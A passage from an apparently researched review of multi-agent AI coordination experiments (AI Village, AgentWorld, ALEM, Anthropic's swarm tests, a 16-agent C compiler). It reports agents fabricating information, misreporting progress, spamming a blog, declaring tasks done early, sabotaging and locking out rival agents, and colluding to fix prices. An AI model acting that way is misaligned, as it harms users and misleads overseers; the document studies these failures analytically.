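In the repeat of the fundraiser, newer models raised only $510 for Doctors Without Borders, against the $5,000 they had asked for on *AI Village Turns 1*, the donation page Opus created. Tekofsky attributes the low total mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers could no longer join the chat and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. Rules against contacting strangers also made it harder to find new donors. But the agents aimed most of their publicity at other agents, who had no money to give. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents, Opus was far more capable than the previous year's models but still posted what almost any definition would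 count as spam, writing 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

The agents did better with a second event, in June 2026. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), another AI-written account, describes how they chose a venue and opened a sign-up page on the first day, then held the event five days later. The 2025 event had taken 33 days. But this time Schiavo helped from the start. She offered them a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the equipment in the room, so the agents did not have to solve the problem that the 2025 agents had failed to solve.

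The agents' own part of the work went more smoothly. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 joined partway through and tested the materials by playing a shy guest who would not ask for help. It found outdated times on the schedule and an activity that left guests stuck. That same day, the team fixed every problem Fable 5 reported.

More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. During the show, Opus 4.8 missed its first cue because it was updating its memory, and Kimi K2.6 twice failed to speak on its turn. The second time, Opus filled in for it. Earlier that evening, spam had appeared on a web page for guests' messages while the agent responsible for the page was paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in the other chat room, noticed the problem in the Village's history and removed the spam. In both cases an agent took over a stuck partner's job,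 which is one of the signs of a shared goal that Bratman's account suggests looking for. The agents also still duplicated work. When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for her helpers, two agents responded with the same file.

The agents also became harder to fool. In a contest in early July 2026, they took turns playing a client whom the others had to help. Gemini 3.5 Flash invented details including an email address, a street address and a supplier's stock. Its teammates often caught such errors within minutes, according to AI Digest's *OpenStag Addons*, whereas o3's mailing list had earlier occupied everyone for four days. In the other room, DeepSeek-V3.2 was running a campaign to add automatic tests to the Village's software, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did most of the work. In reports hours apart, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the share of projects covered as 8% and 50%.

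Agents still got in each other's way even when they were better at catching errors. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, which the organizers published after OpenAI's report of August 26, 2026, reports that agents routinely divide up work without instructions, but that during every goal so far they had damaged shared code repositories or interfered with each other's code. Some also drifted away from the goal altogether. When the Village was supposed to elect a leader in January 2026, all the GPT agents built infrastructure for the election instead.

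### Better models or a better setup?

The organizers mostly credit the models. In the retrospective on 2025, Tekofsky contrasts o3, which regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, with GPT-5.2, which had not done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. The best evidence comes from agents that worked on the same goal at the same time. When the agents built an online museum, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight. Tekofsky also cites a chess tournament in which Opus played 15 matches to Sonnet's eight, but Binksmith's results list only three finished games for Opus, all of them losses, and none for Sonnet. These numbers show that the newer model worked faster, but not necessarily that it achieved more.

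Binksmith reports that the staff also tested the harness by adding a second copy of Opus 4.5, which ran in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. This makes it less likely that the Village's own harness was limiting the agents, although it was an informal judgment about a single model.

The AI Village's setup changed constantly. During 2025 the daily running time doubled from two hours to four, and the number of agents grew from four to ten. The staff also removed o3 after it had spread invented information for months. A team might improve a lot by losing its least reliable member, even if the other models stayed the same. There was only one Village, with one copy of nearly every model, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's belief that the software was broken was typical of the model or came from a few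 bad clicks it happened to write down. Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs" and warns against treating them as controlled measurements.

Sage has tried a few of the Village's goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky writes that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. The retrospective gives no figures, so controlled comparisons of teams with single agents are a better guide to how general this is. Communication did help in one contest, where the agents had a week to finish as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and, by Tekofsky's account, scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

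## AgentWorld and other games that can only be won together

If one agent can do about as well as a whole team, as Sage found with a few of AI Village's goals, the team's result is poor evidence of how well its members coordinate. A test of coordination needs tasks that no member can finish alone, for example because one agent has the ore and only another can smelt it. The members must also be unable to see each other's situation. Otherwise, each could work out the same plan by itself, and nobody would need to report a finished step or ask for a missing part. Games suit this because their designers decide what each player can see and do, and a program can check who won.

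In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 such tasks in an online role-playing game with forests, mines and monsters. Each task has a team of 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. In every round, each agent sees its own surroundings, then uses one of 13 tools, such as harvesting, crafting, handing over an item or sending a chat message. One command covers all the walking and fighting an action requires, so agents rarely fail because they control their characters badly. Agents can't see one another's observations, past actions or reasoning, so they have to talk, which uses up a turn.

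The tasks have limits of 25 to 55 rounds, with an average of 38, although the paper describes them as spanning more than 50. Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents finished 52.0% of the tasks, compared with 45.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 20.0% for DeepSeek R1-70B. None of the four models solved the hardest 27%.

### Making a magic staff

In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have 25 rounds to make a magic staff, which takes five sticks and a bead. The wizard has the only bead, the lumberjack has the only axe, and the woodworker is trained to turn logs into sticks. Since a log yields four sticks, the team needs two logs. If the lumberjack delivers one and leaves, the wizard will be a stick short, and a teammate has to tell the lumberjack to bring another log.

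In one successful run, the lumberjack handed logs to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4, which made the later crafting possible. The stated goal was to equip the wizard, but the checking program only looks for a staff in any agent's inventory, so a run would pass even if the staff never reached the wizard.

Larger tasks have longer chains. In one, ten agents mine ore and coal, smelt iron bars, and forge swords and an axe. Gemini 3 Flash teams completed some of these larger tasks surprisingly quickly. Twenty agents finished a trading task in six rounds, and seven completed a supply chain in 15 rounds with 24 handovers. Small, cheap models can therefore carry out work with many steps that depend on each other, at least when someone gives them a goal, roles and the relevant recipes.

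### Counting the actions that mattered

A team can win while most of its members do nothing useful. To detect this, Shu and colleagues define "Causal Collaboration Effectiveness" (CCE), the share of a team's actions that contributed to its success. A language model first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes backward through the rounds and marks each action that helped make an already marked action possible. If *S* is the set of actions that directly achieved the goal and *T* is the set of all actions, then

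$$C = S \cup \mathrm{ancestors}(S), \qquad \mathrm{CCE} = \frac{|C|}{|T|}$$

where the ancestors of *S* are all the actions that led to it, directly or through other actions. A failed task scores 0.

Suppose a fisher, a woodcutter and a cook have to grill one fish:

| Round | Fisher | Woodcutter | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catches a fish | Chops wood | Asks for a fish and wood |
| 2 | Gives the cook the fish | Gives the cook the wood | Waits |
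| 3 | Catches a second fish | Offers to help | Grills the first fish |

Grilling the fish achieved the goal. It depended on the two handovers, which depended on the catch, the chopping and the cook's request. Six of the nine actions therefore contributed, so the CCE is 6/9, or about 0.67. The second fish, the offer of help and the cook's wait contributed nothing. The cook had nothing better to do than wait, so the metric can penalize sensible patience. If the cook had burned the fish, the score would have been 0.

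Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.320. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed to success, but the average counts every failed task as zero. On the tasks Gemini completed, its average was 0.609, so about three in five actions helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly higher average on the tasks it completed, 0.653.

The judgments behind these numbers seem fairly reliable. A person who labeled 84 actions agreed with the judge model on 69 of them, and two other judge models ranked the four main agent models in the same order. The judge model had instructions to count even marginally helpful actions, so the true shares are probably lower.

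### What went wrong, and whether talking helped

Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 communication errors in Gemini 3 Flash's messages by type. The most common type, at 37.7%, was a stale or redundant message, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. One would expect stale messages from a team whose only record of the project's state is a chat. In 16.4% of the errors, agents confused their roles or asked the wrong teammate for materials, and in 14.8% they got a fact wrong. In another 11.5%, an agent declared the task finished too early, as agents in AI Village often did.

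The evidence that teams collapse late in a task is weaker. Gemini teams reached 71.5% of the tasks' checkpoints on average but finished only 52.0% of the tasks, and Shu and colleagues infer that agents start well and then fail at late-stage coordination. However, the 71.5% average includes finished tasks, which count as 100%. The failed tasks must have averaged only about 41%, so a typical failed team was well short of the end. Checkpoints also don't always mark stages of the work, since one can be that everyone is still alive.

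Teams that talked more were not consistently more successful. GPT-5 Mini teams sent the most messages, 44.1 per task, and came third. Gemini teams sent 11.0 and came first, while DeepSeek teams sent 7.5, usually stayed silent until round 5, and came last. Four models are too few to establish the best amount of talk, but each message takes a turn, so too much talk leaves fewer turns for other actions. In GPT-5 Mini's failed tasks, 26% of its actions were chat.

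What agents say probably matters more than how much they say. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents private calendars and had them find a 20-minute slot when all were free. Teams of DeepSeek v3.2 agents succeeded 22.5% of the time when they talked freely. With a structured record of which slots they had proposed and rejected, they succeeded 38% of the time, and a fixed sequence of searching, proposing and voting raised this to 63%. These teams wrote about twice as much as those that talked freely. But in a simpler task, where two agents pooled clues to answer a question, fixed message types cut the amount of text by 71% without lowering the score.

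AgentWorld teams did much worse without chat. Gemini 3 Flash teams finished 22.9% of tasks without it, and 17.6% when they had a plan written by people but no chat. A coordinator able to read every message raised the rate to 60.0%. These percentages appear to come from a subset of 35 tasks, on which ordinary teams scored 54.3%, so the teams with a plan finished only about two fewer tasks than those without one. Still, the plan did not make up for the lack of chat. An agent that can't hear from its teammates doesn't know when the plan has failed, and may wait indefinitely for materials that nobody is bringing.

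A single agent with all the roles and items finished 28.6%. This supports the claim that the tasks need a team, but the comparison is not quite fair, because ten agents take ten actions per round while one agent takes one, and the single agent played for only 28 rounds on average.

### Plans that include waiting

A plan can handle some of these dependencies if it specifies when to wait. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu et al., 2026), one central model writes a list of actions for every agent, which can include a step such as "wait until your teammate has arrived". A program holds the agent at that step until the condition is true, while the others carry on. The central model plans again if the program finds a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other in a circle, or if a small neural network estimates that events have made the plan outdated.

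You et al. tested the system on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Without extra training, it completed 92.2% of tasks in a standard kitchen, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier language-model method. In a dynamic version of that kitchen, it completed 88.4%, compared with 71.5%. Training raised its scores to 96.1% in the standard kitchen and 93.0% in the dynamic one. Waiting and replanning seem to matter most when conditions change, but the comparison is between whole systems and does not isolate either feature. The central planner also sees the whole game, so its agents never have to find out what a teammate knows.

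### Acting at the same moment

Tasks can also differ in how closely agents must time their actions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game built around this difference. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore a nine-level world for up to 10,000 steps. Some trees, rocks and monsters require two or three agents to act in the same step. Others require a handover, in which one agent starts a job and another finishes it within a few steps. Each new game has a different map and different joint tasks, so agents can't memorize a routine.

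The 13 language models in the study averaged 6.1% of the maximum score on Easy, 6.1% on Medium and 6.2% on Hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on all three, with 18.1%, 18.6% and 15.4%. Harder settings shorten the handover windows and make agents worse at jobs outside their role, but most teams coordinated too rarely for these changes to affect them. No one has come close to the maximum. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, scored 22.1% on Hard, though they stopped after 455 steps. A scripted team that could see the whole map scored 11.4%.

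Tessera and colleagues compared the language models with agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from rewards while playing together. On Hard, the best trained team earned 17.6% of the points for coordination after a billion steps of training. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% without any training on the game. But Gemini could read the rules and notes on how many agents each nearby target required, while the trained agents had to learn what similar signals meant. Removing the rules and notes on coordination, but keeping the ordinary rules, cut the coordination score of another language model, Gemma 4 31B, from 8.8% to 0.7%. Gemini's result is therefore better evidence that a language model can apply written instructions for teamwork than that it would discover the need for teamwork itself.

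Simultaneous tasks need little planning but exact timing. The agents must stand on different sides of the same rock, face it and strike in the same step. On the strict version, where acting alone earns nothing, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%. Handovers were easier because the timing didn't have to be exact.

Construction also requires a long sequence of steps. To build a forge, for example, agents need ten stone, three iron and two coal, and they must first make the tools to mine them. Then they must meet at the site and build together or in quick succession. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for construction, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the trained agents earned nothing. Language models can at least read the recipe, whereas the trained agents have to find the long sequence by trial and error, which is difficult when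 the reward comes only at the end.

Models that played the game well did not always coordinate well. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score among the language models for ordinary achievements on Hard, 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% of the points for coordination. The much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned 5.9% for ordinary achievements and 9.5% for coordination. Removing communication cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3% but lowered its score for ordinary achievements only from 13.8% to 11.6%.

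Gemini also planned ahead more than Gemma 4 31B. Its private notes contained an ordered plan 68.7% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Gemma. One note scheduled a joint action for turn 9, a move for turn 10, and a gift of wood for turn 11, because the forager was about to ask for it. Removing these notes lowered Gemini's coordination score to 13.1%, though Gemini played only ten games per setting, and hardly changed Gemma's score.

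### Games with later models

These papers report no results on either benchmark for the flagship models of late 2026. AgentWorld's four main models were small or old, and the two that Shu and colleagues added, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma 4 26B, are also small. ALEM included two leading models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but no Claude models. Its harness gave agents only their last eight observations and actions, recent messages, and short private notes. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models could do with better memory.

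Later models have played other cooperative games, with mixed results. In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), teams of three agents had to defuse a bomb. One agent sees the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut the wires but can't see. Gemini 3.8 Flash teams succeeded 86% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra teams 55% and Claude Sonnet 5 teams 29%, though Claude ran with its thinking mode off. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent with all the information and the wire cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team of three Luna agents solved 41%. Since Luna could solve most of the puzzles alone, most of the gap comes from the need to coordinate.

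*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results. It tested whether models could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each model wrote a program to play a newer version of Overcooked and could test it only with its own partner program. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen, agents trained by conventional self-play scored 194 with their usual partners and −30 with unfamiliar ones, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their usual partners and 218 with unfamiliar ones. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every earlier method in the comparison when paired with unfamiliar partners in all six kitchens.

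An earlier study found that models such as GPT-5.2 wrote programs that cooperated poorly, but those models could not test and revise their programs. Better models may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The models also finished their programs before play began, so they anticipated what a partner might do but did not have to negotiate during the game.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in live conversation, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone, but scores still fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when a teammate caused a problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for a worse deal. Some of that drop comes from negotiation tests that reward firmness, and the tasks last only three to eight rounds. In the tests of initiative, which are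 closer to joint work, the model has to notice something the team needs that is nobody's job and do it unasked. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of these tests, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 54%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 14%.

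## Anthropic's experiments with swarms of up to 80 agents

Unlike cooperative games, most software projects have no fixed list of moves or clear way to win. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups, of up to 80 agents, working on such projects for hours. All the agents in a group ran on the same Claude model and mostly dealt with one another as peers. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) notes that Anthropic released no paper, appendix or code with these results, so some of the numbers come only from charts.

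### Searching for security flaws

The first experiment had a shared goal but few dependencies between tasks. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and pointed each at a different section of the code.

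With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm also did more work. It generated 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes, while the independent agents generated 6.5 million. Per token, the swarm was still about three times as productive:

| | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
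| Swarm, all flaws | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

The last row excludes roughly half of the flaws the swarm found, which lay outside the projects' core directories, the main folders where the independent agents had to stay. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair because "roughly half" is imprecise and the figures come from one run of each method. If anything, 4.9 is too low, because it counts all of the swarm's tokens, including those spent outside the core directories.

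Most of the swarm's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, which the independent agents lacked. As a result, the experiment can't show how much the forum helped. A better comparison would let the independent agents choose where to search too. They might do badly, because copies of one model could all choose the same places, whereas agents with a forum can agree to spread out.

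The agents in the swarm built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaws, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, but they missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Together, the swarm and the independent agents found 275 flaws. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), explains that coordination may add little here because an agent can find a flaw confined to one piece of code by reading only that piece. In this search, an agent that missed a flaw also did not spoil the other agents' work. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, for example when one agent tells another to check its section for a certain type of flaw. Anthropic also predicts that coordinated, specialized groups will eventually outperform independent searches.

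### Eighty agents write a game

A computer game has many more dependencies. The shop's code depends on how the inventory stores items, and a quest may need a map and a monster that other agents are still writing. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried five models: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (the oldest), Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 5 (the newest).

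In such a repository, an agent changes its own copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project's main version. The merge fraction is the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end of the 12 hours. A low merge fraction means that much of the agents' work never reached the game.

Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, about one per agent per hour, but merged very few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The fraction of pull requests merged fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for these two models.

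Such conflicts are common outside the laboratory too. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In a textual conflict, two pull requests change the same lines, or one changes a file that the other deletes. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the program no longer compiles, for example because one agent changed how a function works and another still uses it the old way. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but its parts rest on contradictory assumptions.

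Xu and colleagues tried to merge pairs of pull requests that coding agents had open at the same time in public projects. Of 601 pairs in which both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, 19.8% had a textual conflict. In about 42% of all the conflicts they found, one agent had deleted a file that another had changed, or both had created the same file with different contents, rather than making competing edits to the same lines.

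Merge conflicts may explain why large groups struggle. If a pull request had a 19.8% chance of conflicting with each of ten others, and these chances were independent, it would have an 89% chance of conflicting with at least one. Real conflicts aren't independent, but merging can still get harder as a group grows, even if each agent works as well as before.

Larger changes are also more likely to conflict. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 unmerged pull requests by agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with the main version. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. Agents could probably avoid some conflicts by merging smaller changes more often.

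They can also avoid conflicts by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured how much they did this with a score called "code sharing". Suppose agent *i* wrote a fraction *p* of file *f*, so that other agents wrote 1 − *p*. The agent's score is the average of 1 − *p* over all files, weighted by *p*:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.75)/1.25, or 0.15. A score of 0 means the agent never worked on a file with anyone else, and a score near 1 means it mostly made small contributions to other agents' files. Anthropic reports the median agent's score in each group.

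Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its files. In Anthropic's view, these models solved the conflict problem "only by hardly working together at all". Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while sharing files relatively heavily.

That judgment of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview may be too harsh, because agents can depend on each other without editing the same files. If one agent's combat code uses another's inventory code, their code-sharing scores can both be 0. Keeping files separate can also be deliberate. When dozens of agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, their software kept each statement in its own file so that many agents could work at once (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Low code sharing would be a bad sign if the separate parts did not fit together,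 but Anthropic gives no measure of how well they fit.

### Bad games and a powerless chief executive

All of the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were incomprehensible, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, which has little to do with coordination. A single agent might have made an equally bad game, but Anthropic reports no single-agent baseline. The agents also had no automatic way to check whether a game was fun, whereas the sixteen agents that wrote a C compiler earlier in 2026 had a large test suite. The merge fraction is therefore better evidence of how well the agents coordinated than the quality of the games is.

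Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the kinds of teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. These differences had little effect, and the games were hard to play even with designated play testers.

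*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the chief executive had a title but no real authority, because it could not cancel work, manage budgets or keep the only official list of tasks. Anthropic describes only a change in the instructions, which supports this reading. The result is therefore weak evidence about lead agents that have better means of directing others. According to Martin, a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers finished a proof in November 2026, but it also had a shared database for claiming tasks and a program that checked its work.

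### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch, or separate line of work, called "mvp-game-loop". ("MVP" means the simplest version of a product that works.) These 18 agents may have been about to write the same part of the game, which would be a larger problem than the duplicate names.

Copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, so they often make the same choice where people would make different ones. Several agents in several runs of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though Anthropic had given them no subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.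 Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

Being alike can help when agents all need to do the same thing. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, with the same costs, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Agents can thus reach an arrangement quickly and unprompted, at least when it doesn't require the division of labor that joint projects usually need.

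In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating, and told each copy that the other players ran the same model. A score of 0 matched a standard prediction for players who choose independently, 1 was the best possible joint result, and −1 was the worst. Several small models scored above 0 when two players had to choose the same action but below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones.

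Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly all the two-player games, so they can split roles with one partner. Sinishaw and colleagues left them out of the team games to save money, so this study doesn't show whether they can do the same in a larger group. The smaller models mostly scored below 0 in the team games when they had three actions to choose from.

Similar choices also cause trouble when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

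Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, offer a simple model of how similar reasoning overloads a system. Suppose three agents share a resource that can serve one of them per round. If each requests it at random a third of the time, the chance that at least two collide is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3-3\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{7}{27}\approx 25.9\%$$

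If the agents always draw the same conclusion from the same history, they all request the resource at once or all hold back, and none of them ever gets it. In Mori and Johnson's experiments, groups of three or four agents overloaded the resource 53.8% of the time with smaller models and 72.5% of the time with larger ones, compared with 26% to 31% for random choice. The models are now old, however, and the comparison between small and large ones did not control for every other difference.

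The agents' similarity may not fully explain the flood of job requests. An agent that asks less often than its rivals risks losing its place, so even agents with very different habits would have had a reason to send requests more often. A limit on requests per agent could have stopped the flood without the agents having to agree on anything. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle on rules, though it notes that this depends on their willingness to collaborate.

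It is also unclear whether mixing models would prevent agents' work from clashing. Xu and colleagues found textual conflicts in 41.7% of pairs of pull requests from different products, about twice the rate for pairs from the same product. The two groups of pairs came from different projects, so mixing products may not have caused the higher rate, but it evidently wasn't enough to prevent conflicts.

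### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents that coordinate also have to tell each other what they know. Since the 1980s, social psychologists have used "hidden profile" tests to study how human groups fail at this. In these tests, the facts that every member knows point to the wrong choice. Each member also has a private fact, and the group can find the right choice only by combining these private facts. Members aren't told that their information differs.

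*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, are ready to receive evacuees. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still get there by the driveway.

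In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying property, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Random voting would have produced a majority for the better option 31% of the time, so most models' groups did about as well as chance or worse.

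The older models that Li and colleagues tested had the same difficulty. Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. To find out why, the researchers made every agent in a group disclose everything it knew at the start. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could reason about the facts once they had them, but they normally failed to share them.

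Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. A simple procedure raised accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, although nobody told the agents that their information differed. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summarize the strongest evidence before voting. Fixed steps also helped with the calendars in MASBench, where free conversation had failed.

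Discussion seemed to help larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but the groups of seven faced only five tasks, and these differed from the tasks given to groups of three. Human groups make the same mistake. In Li and colleagues' tests, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

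In a long project, the only agent to read an error message is in a similar position to the agent that knows about the dam. It has to realize that the others may not know about the error, and keep raising it if they have already settled on a plan. Anthropic's test covers one short discussion, so even Mythos 5's score doesn't show that its groups would keep sharing such facts for days.

An agent can also trust others too much, like the agents in AI Village that searched for o3's invented mailing list. To test this, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch lies by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models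 fell to 62%. Making agents more skeptical would not solve both problems, because an agent that distrusts any report that only one agent makes would also ignore the one warning about the dam.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested agents without a shared goal. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic doubts that greater intelligence alone produces coordination. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance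 contest between the three languages. In one, the agent working in Rust privately expected the contest to favor Rust and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a metric for its own benefit. The other two agents gave up their tasks gracefully. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that two of the three users therefore did not get what they had asked for.

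## Sixteen agents writing a C compiler

Claude Opus 4.6 merged very little of its work on Anthropic's fantasy games, but in early 2026 it wrote a working C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes giving this job to 16 agents. They wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three families of processors.

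The team had no lead agent, and its members could not message each other. They coordinated through a shared code repository managed by Git, a program that records and combines changes to code.

### One agent's cycle

A short script ran each agent in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, the script started a new one with the same instructions and no memory of the last. (One agent accidentally shut down the program running its own loop.)

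Each new session began with a fresh copy of the repository. The agent read the progress files, which Carlini had told all the agents to keep up to date, and chose a task, usually the "next most obvious" one, such as handling C's "if" statements. It claimed the task by adding a file named "parse_if_statement.txt" to a folder of current tasks and sending the change to the shared repository. If another agent had just claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the slower agent had to pick a different task.

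The agent then wrote and tested its code. It downloaded the other agents' latest changes, merged them with its own and resolved any conflicts, which were frequent. Finally, it sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim.

Agents in this system did not need to remember anything between sessions, because the project state was in the repository. Agents stuck on a bug often left a list of failed approaches, which saved the next session from repeating them.

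Claims can prevent a lot of duplicate work. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested a tool that stores agents' claims in Git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled.

But a similar system failed at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. As Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long or never released it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, so an unreleased claim held up only that task.

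Even without locks, Cursor's agents made small, safe changes and left the hard problems to others. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks. Hundreds of agents organized this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Carlini's agents may have managed without planners because they could see from failing tests which hard problems remained.

### Sixteen agents, one bug

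At first, the agents also used the tests to divide the work. There were hundreds of tests, so each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent picked a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

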